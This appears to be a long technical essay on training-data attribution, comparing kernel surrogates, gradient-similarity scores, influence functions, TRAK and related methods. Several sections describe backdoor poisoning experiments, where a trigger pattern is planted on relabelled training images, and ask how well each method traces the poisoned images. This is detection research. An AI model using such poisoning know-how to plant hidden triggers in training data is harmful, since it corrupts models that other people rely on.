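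Qadeer and colleagues identify a mechanism that could make surrogates of ReLU networks fragile. The output of a single unit, v·max(0, wx + b), changes continuously with x, but its derivative with respect to b is v when wx + b is positive and 0 when it is negative. If a tiny change in x switches the unit on, the gradient jumps, and so do the kernel values computed from it. The surrogate may therefore jump where the network does not. The last-layer kernel avoids this because it uses activations and no derivatives. This mechanism can't explain the results of Engel and colleagues' attacks, however, because they used smooth sigmoid units.

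### More training data

Engel and colleagues list a second limitation, that kernel machines and networks improve at different rates as training data increases. The evidence comes from *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, where a convolutional network learned to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. Test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of training images, so a larger β means faster improvement.

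| Model | Exponent β | Factor by which ten times the data cuts the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 2.03 |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 1.63 |
| Tangent kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 1.53 |
| After kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 1.27 |
| After kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1.25 |

The after kernels have the smallest exponents, even though the kernel from 64,000 images is more accurate than the one from 16,000. Their features already contain what the network learned from its images, and training the kernel machine on more data doesn't improve those features, whereas training a network on more data would.

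These exponents belong to kernels that stayed fixed while the kernel machine's training set grew. A network's own after kernel does keep up with the network when it is refitted to the images the network trained on. A surrogate that explains a particular checkpoint is an example of the second case, because it uses that checkpoint's kernel and the network's own training examples. I think Engel and colleagues therefore concede more than they need to. The exponents rule out using one checkpoint's kernel to predict how the network would behave with ten times the data, but they aren't evidence against the surrogate's agreement with the checkpoint itself.

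### Same outputs, different computation

Even if a surrogate passed all of these tests, one could object that it reaches its answers differently from the network. A kernel machine compares each new input with stored training examples and adds up the results. The network doesn't store examples or compare inputs with them, so agreement in outputs can't make the kernel machine's process a description of the network's.

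Some recent work on other kinds of surrogate builds this objection into its tests. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) asks whether simple rules can stand in for pre-trained models that make predictions from tables of data. The study sets four conditions, which it checks over 49 datasets: the rule's outputs must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy must be within three points, Cohen's kappa between the two models' answers must be at least 0.8, and the match must survive an intervention on the model. Cohen's kappa is the agreement in answers corrected for chance,

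κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of inputs on which the answers coincide and c is the share that would coincide if the models were unrelated. If the answers split evenly between the two classes, the BERT surrogates would pass this condition, with a kappa of about 0.87 for the trace kernel and 0.97 for the last-layer kernel.

The fourth condition addresses the objection. The experimenter alters the model so that only the components in the rule remain, then checks whether the rule still matches. A rule that tracks the model's outputs should fail this test if the model relies on other components. A kernel surrogate explains predictions in terms of training examples instead of components, so the corresponding intervention is to change the training set and retrain the network. Unlike the three agreement measures, the linear datamodeling score tests a surrogate this way.

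Engel and colleagues accept the objection in part. They write that they have "no guarantee" that the surrogate performs "reasoning" in the same manner as the network, and claim only to have shown that the two are strongly coupled. Because of this coupling, they suggest that the surrogate's structure can serve as a potential explanation that connects decisions on new inputs to specific training data. On the most limited reading of their work, they say, this is an assumption that one must test again for every new pair of network and surrogate. The advice is sound, since tau varied from 0.700 to 0.882 across their own networks. But a test that only compares outputs can't confirm that a surrogate works like the network, though it can reject a poor one. As a next step, they propose a closer approximation that would compute the tangent kernel at several points in training instead of only at the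 end.

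## Comparison with gradient-similarity scores

Many attribution methods rank training examples by how well their gradients match the new input's gradient at a single checkpoint, without fitting a surrogate. These scores use the same components as the surrogate's contributions, but each omits or replaces some of them, which can change the top-ranked training examples.

### The factors in each score

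With a single logit, the dot product of two output gradients, ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ), is the tangent kernel K(x, xᵢ). Example i's contribution is this value times a weight. The dot product alone measures how strongly the outputs on x and xᵢ move together, but not whether example i raises or lowers the output on x. In the earlier example with two dogs and two cats, Cat 1 had the second-highest kernel value (0.4) but lowered the dog logit more than any other image.

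Other scores compare loss gradients. Let ∇ℓ(x) be the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the loss on x. By the chain rule it equals ℓ′(x)∇f(x), where ℓ′(x) is the loss derivative on x, so

∇ℓ(x)·∇ℓ(xᵢ) = ℓ′(x) ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

A small gradient step of size η on example i alone lowers the loss on x by about η times the dot product of the loss gradients on i and x. The table compares the scores for a network with a single logit.

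| Score | Formula | Label needed for x? |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of output gradients | K(x, xᵢ) | No |
| Cosine of output gradients | K(x, xᵢ) / √(K(x, x) K(xᵢ, xᵢ)) | No |
| Output gradient on x with loss gradient on xᵢ | ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ) | No |
| Dot product of loss gradients | ℓ′(x) ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ) | Yes |
| Cosine of loss gradients | The cosine of output gradients, with its sign flipped if ℓ′(x) and ℓ′ᵢ have opposite signs | Yes |
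| Surrogate contribution | αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b/N | No |

The negative of the third score is the contribution of a surrogate whose weights are the loss derivatives. Tsai and colleagues obtain it by replacing the loss on x with the network's output in TracIn, which sums products of gradients over several checkpoints.

The label matters because ℓ′(x) depends on it. If a two-class network with one logit gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, ℓ′(x) is −0.3 when the label of x is 1 and 0.7 when it is 0. Changing the label therefore reverses the sign of every score and the ranking. Engel and colleagues reject loss-based kernels because they also want to explain predictions on unlabelled data. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by using the network's predicted class as the label. The scores then identify which training examples support the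 prediction, whether or not it is correct.

With several classes, the dot product of loss gradients is

Σ_c Σ_{c′} ℓ′_c(x) ℓ′_{i,c′} K_{cc′}(x, xᵢ)

The gradient-similarity score uses the kernel entries for all pairs of classes, including the off-diagonal entries that the trace kernel omits. In a surrogate built on the full kernel with loss derivatives as weights, example i contributes to every logit, and the score combines these contributions into one number. A contribution that raises the logit of x's labelled class increases the score, and one that raises any other logit decreases it.

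### Examples that the network already fits

The factor ℓ′ᵢ makes the score small for every training example that the network fits well. Suppose one training image closely resembles x, with a kernel value of 90, and the network gives its correct class a probability of 0.999. Another image has a kernel value of 2, and the network gives its correct class a probability of 0.5. The loss derivatives are −0.001 and −0.5, so the products ℓ′ᵢK are −0.09 and −1. The second image's score is about 11 times larger in magnitude, even though it barely resembles x.

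*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls this effect the low-loss penalty. In an experiment that trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 and MNIST together, it found that a training example and others like it can be influential even when the example's loss is low. Closely related examples can together lower their own losses, and attackers who plant malicious training data rely on this group effect.

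A small regression shows how the group effect arises. Let f(x) = θx, with half the squared error as the loss and a weight-decay penalty of θ²/2. The training set is n copies of one example with input 1 and target 1. Training ends at θ = n/(n + 1), and each copy contributes 1/(n + 1) to the output at x = 1. A single copy contributes 0.5, while 99 copies contribute 0.01 each and 0.99 together. The loss derivative gives the right weight for each copy in this exact sum, but a list of the highest-scoring individual examples could miss the whole group.

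The 2022 paper proposes dividing each gradient by its length so that similarity, rather than the size of the loss, determines the ranking.

### What cosine normalisation changes

Normalisation affects output gradients and loss gradients differently. Engel and colleagues normalise output gradients, which contain no loss derivative, and then fit a separate weight for each training example. Cosine similarity between loss gradients uses no fitted weights, and its normalisation removes the size of the loss derivatives as well as the length of the output gradients.

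With a single logit, the score depends on each loss derivative only through its sign. Under cross-entropy, the derivative is negative for class 1 and positive for class 0. The score is therefore the cosine of the output gradients, multiplied by 1 if x and the training example have the same label and by −1 if they don't. A training example from the other class can get a positive score only if the cosine between its output gradient and that of x is negative.

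With more classes, some information about the predicted probabilities survives. Hanawa and colleagues worked this out for logistic regression, where each logit is a linear function of the input. Let r be the list of an example's loss derivatives, one per class, so that r_c is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if c is the example's class. Then

cosine of loss gradients = cos(r(x), rᵢ) × cos(x, xᵢ)

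If x and example i have the same class, cos(r(x), rᵢ) can't be negative, because corresponding entries of r(x) and rᵢ never have opposite signs. For example, suppose there are three classes and the model classifies x as a dog with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so r(x) is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A dog in the training set with probabilities (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) has a cosine of 0.96 with r(x), even though its loss derivatives are about a tenth of the size. A cat in the training set with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has a cosine of −0.5.

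In a deep network, the last layer's contribution to the loss-gradient dot product has the same form, with the final activations in place of the inputs. The earlier layers add terms that don't split into two factors. Even so, Hanawa and colleagues found that cos(r(x), rᵢ) was also essential to the score's behaviour on a convolutional network.

### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues compared similarity scores using three tests, which they describe as minimal requirements. A score that fails any of them is unsuitable, but a score that passes all three may still give wrong explanations.

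- Model randomisation: the ranking of the training examples must change when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one.
- Identical class: the highest-scoring training example must belong to the class that the model predicts for the test input.
- Identical subclass: the experimenters split the original classes at random into two new ones, A and B, and train the model to tell A from B. For a correctly classified test input, the highest-scoring training example must come from the same original class. If the model has learned only that cats and frogs both belong to A, a frog is not an acceptable explanation for a cat.

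The last two tests concern plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues argue that users stop trusting a model that justifies the answer "cat" by pointing to a dog, even when the answer is correct.

They ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and neural networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The table shows average success rates for some of the scores.

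| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Dot product of loss gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product of last-layer activations | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine of activations from all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
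| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of loss gradients, the only score that did well on all three tests. The averages make the dot product of loss gradients look better than it was on neural networks, because they include logistic regression. That model has no hidden layers, so the averages for the activation scores leave it out. On the seven neural networks alone, the dot product passed the identical class test only 53% of the time, compared with 89% for the cosine of last-layer activations.

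The dot product fails because some training examples have long gradients. An unsuitable training example j scores higher than a suitable example i whenever the length of j's gradient times its cosine with the test gradient exceeds the length of i's gradient. If j's gradient is 50 times longer than i's, a cosine of 0.03 is enough for j to score higher, even if i's cosine is 1. Hanawa and colleagues found that few training images had such long gradients, but that the dot product selected them repeatedly, regardless of the test image's class.

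A loss gradient is long if the loss derivative is large or the output gradient is long. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the long gradients often come from large loss derivatives. The dot product passed the identical class test every time for a logistic regression with 35% accuracy, 71% of the time for a small convolutional network with 72% accuracy, and 26% of the time for MobileNetV2 with 89% accuracy. A model that fits most of its training images has large loss derivatives on only a few, and those few dominate every ranking. This is only a likely explanation, because the models also differ in other ways.

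Normalisation does not fix every score. For influence functions, it raised the success rate on the small CIFAR-10 network only from 10% to 12%. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which uses the identical class test as a minimal requirement, notes that chance is 10% for ten equally common classes.

### What the class tests leave out

The loss-gradient cosine's near-perfect score on the identical class test is less impressive because its formula favours matching labels. It contains the label of each training example and the predicted label of the test input. The cosine of last-layer activations, which doesn't use labels to compare inputs, reached 0.888. The subclass test is more informative, because labels A and B don't reveal the original class. On that test, the loss-gradient cosine scored 0.753, barely ahead of the cosine of all hidden activations,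 and cos(r(x), rᵢ) alone did no better than chance.

A score can also pass the identical class test without using the model. On MNIST, cosine similarity between raw pixels found a training digit of the right class 94% of the time, because handwritten digits of the same class look alike. Hanawa and colleagues therefore also need the randomisation test.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the identical class test to fine-tuned language models. It checks whether the highest-scoring training examples share a label with the test example, such as its task, its source dataset or whether its content is safe. On the safety labels, the general-purpose text-embedding model GTE-Small beat both the paper's own method, AirRep, and the gradient-based method LoGra. The paper attributes AirRep's result to the lack of harmful content in its training data.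 But GTE-Small did better without any information about the fine-tuned model, so here too the test measures how well a score groups similar texts and is weak evidence of why the model produced its output.

Engel and colleagues consider such tests insufficient because they want a kernel to reflect the network's behaviour on individual inputs. They still cite Hanawa and colleagues' results as one reason for normalising the trace kernel. This support is indirect because Hanawa and colleagues tested cosines of loss gradients, which depend on labels, rather than the tangent kernel of the outputs.

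### Finding poisoned training images

Engel and colleagues tested retrieval on a backdoor attack, where the training images responsible for the errors are known. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to "deer", and trained a convolutional network on the altered data. The network learned to associate the square with the label, so it classified nearly every test image as a deer once they added a square. The task is to trace these wrong predictions back to the poisoned training images.

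For each test image, they found the five most similar training images according to a kernel. They flagged the test image as poisoned if at least three of the five were poisoned. They applied this rule to the ordinary test images and to a copy of each with the square added. Precision is the share of flagged images that had the square, and recall is the share of images with the square that were flagged. Five training images chosen at random would include three or more poisoned ones less than 1% of the time.

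They also fitted a surrogate with each kernel and compared its outputs with the network's, using tau and the accuracy difference in percentage points.

| Kernel | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Tau, clean images | Tau, poisoned images | Accuracy difference, clean | Accuracy difference, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Trace, not normalised | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.87 | +0.13 |
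| Projected trace | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.565 | 0.418 | +0.09 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.554 | 0.665 | +0.07 | −1.3 |
| Embedding | 99.71 | 100.00 | 0.430 | 0.261 | −2.73 | −13.98 |
| Last-layer | 1.65 | 50.61 | 0.552 | 0.454 | −3.50 | −81.25 |

With the trace kernel, the rule caught the poisoned copies of all 10,000 test images and wrongly flagged about one clean image. The rule did almost as well with four other kernels, but their surrogates agreed with the network to very different degrees. With the unnormalised trace kernel, the rule missed three poisoned images, but tau on the poisoned images was only 0.125.

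As on ordinary test images, tau probably depends here on the order of many probabilities close to 1, which makes it a harsh measure. The unnormalised trace kernel's surrogate came within 0.13 points of the network's accuracy on these images, so its low tau mostly reflects how it ordered them rather than wrong answers.

The embedding kernel has a more serious gap. On at least 1,398 of the 10,000 poisoned images, the network answered "deer" and the embedding surrogate did not. On those images, the surrogate's contributions would explain an answer the network did not give, although the five most similar training images still exposed the attack in every case. This count follows from the poisoned accuracies, which must treat "deer" as the correct answer. If they used the true labels, the network would be right on only about a tenth of the images, and the last-layer surrogate couldn't be 81 points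 worse.

The precision of 1.65% and recall of 50.61% reported for the last-layer kernel can't both be right. That recall means 5,061 correct flags, so precision would be about 34% even if the rule had also flagged every clean image. The two numbers may be swapped, since a recall of 1.65% means 165 correct flags, and with 161 false ones the precision would be 50.61%. Either way, the kernel fails at retrieval. It is also strange that its surrogate fails on poisoned images, because the network itself computes "deer" from a linear function of the same activations. The fit may have gone wrong, so this row is weak evidence about last-layer kernels in general.

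The kernels that succeeded use no loss derivative, which is an advantage in this task. A network that has learned the backdoor fits the poisoned training images well, so the dot product of loss gradients would tend to rank them low. The unnormalised trace kernel retrieved them as reliably as the normalised one, so output gradients with large norms did no harm here. The experiment doesn't show how much the gradients add beyond detecting a yellow square, because Engel and colleagues compared only kernels taken from the network.

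Retrieval and agreement differ because they use different parts of the surrogate. The flagging rule uses only the order of the kernel values for the top five images, while the surrogate's output depends on every kernel value, the fitted weights and the bias. A kernel can therefore put the right five images at the top while its surrogate gives the wrong answer, and a surrogate that agrees closely with the network may still assign its largest contributions to the wrong examples.

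The kernel values may be enough to find suspicious training data without fitting a surrogate. But showing that the poisoned images account for the prediction "deer" requires their total contribution to the deer logit in a surrogate that also predicts "deer", and the flagging rule does not compute that total.

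## Predicting the effect of removing training examples

Adding up the contributions of the poisoned images would show how much of the surrogate's deer logit they account for, but someone deciding which data to delete needs to know how the network would classify the same picture if it had trained without those images. Both quantities can be computed exactly for a kernel machine, and they can differ by a factor of more than ten.

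### Contributions and removal effects in one kernel machine

Kernel ridge regression fits weights that minimise the squared error on the training targets plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of the fitted function. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between a query x and each training input, and y the list of targets. The weights are α = Gy, where G = (K + λI)⁻¹, and the prediction is f(x) = k(x)·α. Training example i contributes αᵢK(x, xᵢ) to f(x).

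We can find the removal effect without fitting the machine again. Change the target yᵢ to the value that a machine fitted without example i predicts at xᵢ. Adding example i with this new target gives that machine no reason to change, so it is still the best fit, and example i gets a weight of zero. Changing yᵢ by δ changes αᵢ by Gᵢᵢδ, so the weight reaches zero when δ = −αᵢ/Gᵢᵢ. The same change moves the prediction at x by δ times k(x)·G₍:,i₎, where G₍:,i₎ is column i of G. If f₋ᵢ is the function fitted without example i, then

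f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = (k(x)·G₍:,i₎) αᵢ / Gᵢᵢ

The removal effect is positive here when the output falls.

Suppose that two training examples and the query are identical, so every kernel value is 1. Both targets are 1 and λ is 0.1. Each example has a weight of 0.476 and contributes 0.476 to the prediction of 0.952. If we remove one example, the kernel machine still predicts 1/1.1 = 0.909 from the other, so the output falls by only 0.043, about an eleventh of the removed example's contribution. Removing both reduces the output to zero, a drop equal to the sum of their contributions. The effects of removing each example alone add up to 0.087, less than a tenth of that drop.

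Expanding the inverse matrix shows where the two measures diverge:

(k(x)·G₍:,i₎) / Gᵢᵢ = K(x, xᵢ) − k₋ᵢ(x)·G₋ᵢkᵢ

k₋ᵢ(x) and kᵢ list the other training examples' kernel values with x and with xᵢ, and G₋ᵢ is the inverse matrix for the training set without example i. The subtracted term is the value of K(x, xᵢ) that a regression on the other examples would predict. So the removal effect uses the same weight as the contribution but counts only the part of the similarity that the other examples can't predict. For the two copies, that part is 1 − 0.909 = 0.091, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.476 gives a removal effect of 0.043.

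This also explains why, in the earlier linear model, removing example A lowered the output from 2 to 1.5 even though A contributed nothing to it. A's kernel value with the query was 0, but a regression on B alone would predict 0.5 for it, so the remainder is −0.5. Multiplying the remainder by A's weight of −1 gives a removal effect of 0.5.

The contribution and the removal effect are equal when the gradients of different training examples are orthogonal, because then no example can account for another's similarity to the query. In training sets with thousands of similar images per class, the gradients are far from orthogonal. The formula also assumes that the kernel stays fixed, but retraining without example i would change the network's gradients, which a kernel from the original checkpoint can't capture.

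### The influence function and leverage

Koh and Liang's influence function estimates the removal effect from the trained parameters θ*. Suppose that the training loss counts example i with weight 1 + ε instead of 1. The gradient of the total loss must stay at zero as ε changes, so the best parameters move at a rate of −H⁻¹∇ℓ(xᵢ), where H is the Hessian of the total loss. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1, and extrapolating the rate that far gives

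f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) ≈ −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

In the linearised network, the gradients no longer depend on the parameters, and all the terms of H that contain second derivatives of the network's output disappear. If gᵢ is the gradient of the output on example i at θ*, ℓ″ᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that output, and λ is the strength of the weight decay, then

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) ≈ −ℓ′ᵢ g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ, with H = Σⱼ ℓ″ⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI

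If H⁻¹ were the identity matrix, this would be the loss derivative times the tangent kernel, which has the same form as a contribution. H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which many training examples already constrain the parameters.

For squared error, the estimate equals the exact removal effect multiplied by λGᵢᵢ, a factor between 0 and 1. One minus this factor is the example's leverage, or how much the prediction at xᵢ changes per unit change in yᵢ. For the two copies the factor is 0.524, so the influence function predicts a drop of 0.023 instead of 0.043. If the machine can fit all its training data, the factor goes to zero as λ does, and so does the predicted effect of removing any example. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact effect for squared error and an approximation for other losses.

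### TRAK step by step

Park and colleagues wanted predictions of removal effects without the thousands of retrained models that the most accurate methods needed. TRAK starts by linearising the network at its final parameters, which turns a two-class network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. To handle more classes, it uses a single output,

f = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), exactly the loss of a two-class logistic regression. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, f is log 4, or 1.39, and both formulas give a loss of 0.22. The scores therefore explain the network's confidence in the labelled class, whereas Engel and colleagues' surrogate explains each logit separately.

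Next, TRAK applies a random projection to every gradient, which leaves k numbers per example. Park and colleagues used 4,000 for their two-class tasks and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They then estimate how the regression would change without example i by taking a single step of Newton's method from the fitted parameters towards the solution without that example. For logistic regression this gives the influence function with the leverage correction. They found that the correction and the second derivatives of the loss had little effect or made the scores worse, so they dropped both. The score for one model is

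τᵢ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(x) is the projected gradient for x and Φ stacks the projected gradients of the training examples. The factor 1 − pᵢ is −ℓ′ᵢ, so the score has the linearised influence function's form, with ΦᵀΦ in place of H.

The fourth step averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the training data, partly to smooth out differences due to random seeds. The subsets also change how the method treats duplicates. In the example with two copies, removing one lowers the output by 0.043 if the other is present and by 0.909 if it is absent. If half the subsets include the other copy, the average drop is 0.476, which by symmetry equals the copy's contribution.

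Finally, TRAK shrinks every score towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 nonzero scores per test image. The step assumes that a prediction depends on few training examples, but Engel and colleagues found contributions spread over thousands. Both can be true, because an example can make a sizeable contribution to a prediction even if removing it would barely change the prediction.

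### The linear datamodeling score

To test such scores, Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter draws random subsets of the training set, trains models on each one, and records their output on a test example. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of the attribution scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over test examples.

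For example, suppose that four training examples have scores of 3, 2, −1 and 0.5.

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Examples 1 and 2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Examples 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Examples 2 and 4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Examples 3 and 4 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The predictions swap the two middle subsets and place the others correctly, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Rank correlation depends only on the order, so predictions that are several times too large don't lower it. Since the subsets all have the same size, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either. If an explanation's terms must add up to a particular logit, rank correlation can't show whether they do.

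Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets containing half of the training data, to average out variation from the random seed. They compared TRAK with seven existing methods, including TracIn, the influence function and datamodels. The datamodels method retrains the network on many random subsets and fits a linear regression to predict the network's output from the examples included in each subset. The table gives the scores for TRAK and these three methods, with the number of trained models each used in parentheses.

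| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.056 (100) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.1445 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

On CIFAR-10, TRAK took 20 minutes of computing and the datamodels took 2,500. Datamodels can overtake TRAK with more retrained models, so the table shows TRAK's advantage in computing time, not a limit on how well datamodels can predict. Park and colleagues computed the influence function's gradients for the last layer only, because with more layers its estimate failed to converge or ran out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer's activations on QNLI, it scored about the same as the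 influence function, 0.195, compared with 0.589 for the full gradients and 100 models. The weak results for influence functions may therefore come mostly from leaving out the other layers.

TRAK gets most of its accuracy from averaging over models. On the cat and dog images, it scored 0.516 with 100 models and 0.096 with one. An average over 100 networks describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas a surrogate explains a particular checkpoint. The low score with one model is a serious limitation for anyone who has only one network and wants to explain it.

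### What the inverse matrix adds

Park and colleagues also removed parts of the formula one at a time, using the cat and dog images. The standard version scored 0.499, compared with 0.391 without the loss derivative and 0.056 without the inverse matrix. Without the inverse matrix, each score is the loss derivative times the projected tangent kernel, which is also the form of the terms in the exact sum for homogeneous networks trained with weight decay. A decomposition that reproduces the output can therefore be nearly useless for predicting the effect of changing the data. However, the version without the inverse matrix also averaged its scores over many models and used loss derivatives instead of fitted weights, so its result doesn't measure how well Engel and colleagues' contributions would do.

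The training texts that most affect a language model's answer can differ from those that most resemble the query. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter mT5 on about 1.56 million short texts and looked for the ones that taught it particular facts. BM25, a standard word-matching search method, was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 means a correct text always comes first. The researchers then deleted texts, fine-tuned again, and checked 50 facts that the original model had answered correctly. Deleting TRAK's picks lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's picks and 12% for all the texts labelled as stating the facts. The model could evidently learn most of the facts without any text that stated them outright, possibly by combining other facts or by learning from the form of a sentence.

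### Errors in TRAK's approximations

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) mathematically compares TRAK's estimate at each step with the true effect of removing a training example, for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The analysis assumes that the data come from a model of the same form with true parameters β*, and that the loss is strongly convex in the model's output. It covers two extremes, a query that is the removed training example and a query that is independent of the training set. The table shows how each quantity scales with the number of training examples n, the number of parameters d and the number of projected features k, leaving out logarithmic factors and arbitrarily small powers of n.

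| Quantity | Query is the training example | Query is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True removal effect | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from linearising | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | ‖β*‖²/n^1.5 | ‖β*‖/n^1.5 |
| TRAK score after projection | (k/d) ‖β*‖²/n | √(k/d) ‖β*‖/n |

The error from the leave-one-out formula matters little because it shrinks faster than the removal effect as the training set grows. The linearisation error is of the same order as the removal effect, so its relative size doesn't shrink, and it can substantially change the ranking of training examples. But removing a training example has an effect larger by a factor of ‖β*‖ when the query is that example than when the query is unrelated, and the linearised estimate preserves this gap. TRAK can therefore separate strongly influential examples from weak ones even when it misorders examples of similar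 influence.

Projection narrows the gap because it multiplies the large scores by k/d and the small ones by only √(k/d). To keep the two groups apart, k must be much larger than d/‖β*‖². Tong and colleagues ran a simulation with 200 parameters and measured the ratio of the 5th percentile of the effects on the training examples themselves to the 95th percentile of the effects on unrelated queries. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearisation. It was 1.11 with projection to 100 dimensions and 0.89 with projection to 50, where the groups overlapped.

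If this scaling held for the 820,394-parameter network that Engel and colleagues projected to 10,240 features, TRAK's gap between the two groups would shrink about ninefold. But the proof doesn't cover such a network if it has more parameters than training examples, as most image classifiers do. Park and colleagues' experiments also show that the theory is incomplete for such networks. Their datamodeling score rose with k at first and then fell, although a larger k always preserves the gradients better. They suggest that projection also acts as regularisation. Tong and colleagues report patterns on CIFAR-10 similar to those in their simulations, but their analysis of models with more parameters than examples is only preliminary.

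### A Gaussian process on tangent features

Tailor and colleagues use the same gradients to ask how much a set of training examples reduces uncertainty about the output. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose covariance is a kernel, in this case the after kernel. After the process has seen the training inputs, the variance of its output at x is

v(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)·Gk(x)

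with the noise variance σ² in place of λ. The score of a set S, which they call information loss, is half the logarithm of the ratio between the variance after removing S and the variance with all the data. It measures the increase in entropy at x. The targets don't appear in the formula, so the score does not show whether an example raised or lowered the output.

In the example with two copies, if σ² is 0.1, the variance is 1/21 with both copies, 1/11 with one and 1 with neither. Removing one copy reduces the information by ½ ln(21/11) = 0.32 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Removing both reduces it by ½ ln 21 = 1.52 nats, more than twice as much. Scoring the whole set therefore accounts for redundancy that adding individual scores would miss.

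Finding the best set is expensive, so they also use information gain, which measures how much S alone reduces the variance. The information loss and the information gain of a set approach the same value when the noise is large. To build a set, they repeatedly add the example with the highest

(covariance with the query)² / (σ² + variance at the example)

where the covariance and variance take into account the examples already in the set. The covariance is the kernel value minus what the chosen examples account for, just like the remainder in the formula for the removal effect. Once one copy is in the set, the covariance between the second copy and the query falls from 1 to 0.09. The method will then usually choose a different example.

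Tailor and colleagues tested how well these sets change predictions by removing the chosen training examples of the query's own class, retraining the network and counting how many correct predictions became wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, their three variants caused more errors than any other method at every set size. On CIFAR-10, TRAK was nearly as good. For BERT on a textual entailment task, an influence function with a better approximation of the Hessian did best when they removed few examples.

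However, TRAK and this influence function almost completely failed a backdoor test. Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 50 training images in each class, gave them a wrong label, and checked how many of them each method ranked in its top 50 for each query with the pattern. Information loss found all of them and similarity of last-layer activations found 98.5%, but the influence function found 5.8% and TRAK found 0.9%, no more than random choice.

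This may happen for two reasons. The trained network fits the poisoned images well, so the low-loss penalty applies. The images are also redundant, because removing one leaves 49 others with the same pattern and label. The true effect of removing a single poisoned image is therefore probably close to zero, and a method that predicts this is doing what it was designed to do. The failure would matter more if the method also predicted that removing all 50 would have no effect.

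### Differentiating through training

All the methods so far summarise training by the gradients at its end. One can instead differentiate the whole training run with respect to the weight wᵢ of each example in the loss. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the derivative of the final parameters is

dθ_T/dwᵢ = −η Σₜ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θₜ)

where θₜ are the parameters at step t and Hₜ is the Hessian of the total loss there. Each term starts with the push that example i gave the parameters at step t, then tracks how the later steps amplified or reduced it. No fixed kernel is needed, since each step has its own gradient and Hessian. If both stay constant and training continues long enough, the sum converges to −H⁻¹∇ℓ(xᵢ), as in the influence function. The influence function is therefore what remains when one ignores how the network changed during training.

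*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes the sum practical to compute with a method called SOURCE, which divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and Hessians as constant within each one. With a single model, SOURCE had higher datamodeling scores than the baseline methods, and several segments usually worked better than one. With several models, it scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, where it was still better at choosing examples whose removal changes a prediction.

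The correlations dropped sharply for all tested methods when the subsets left out only one training example. Removing one example usually changes the output so little that differences between training runs can hide the change. Most of the evidence for these methods therefore concerns removing large groups, although the methods score individual examples.

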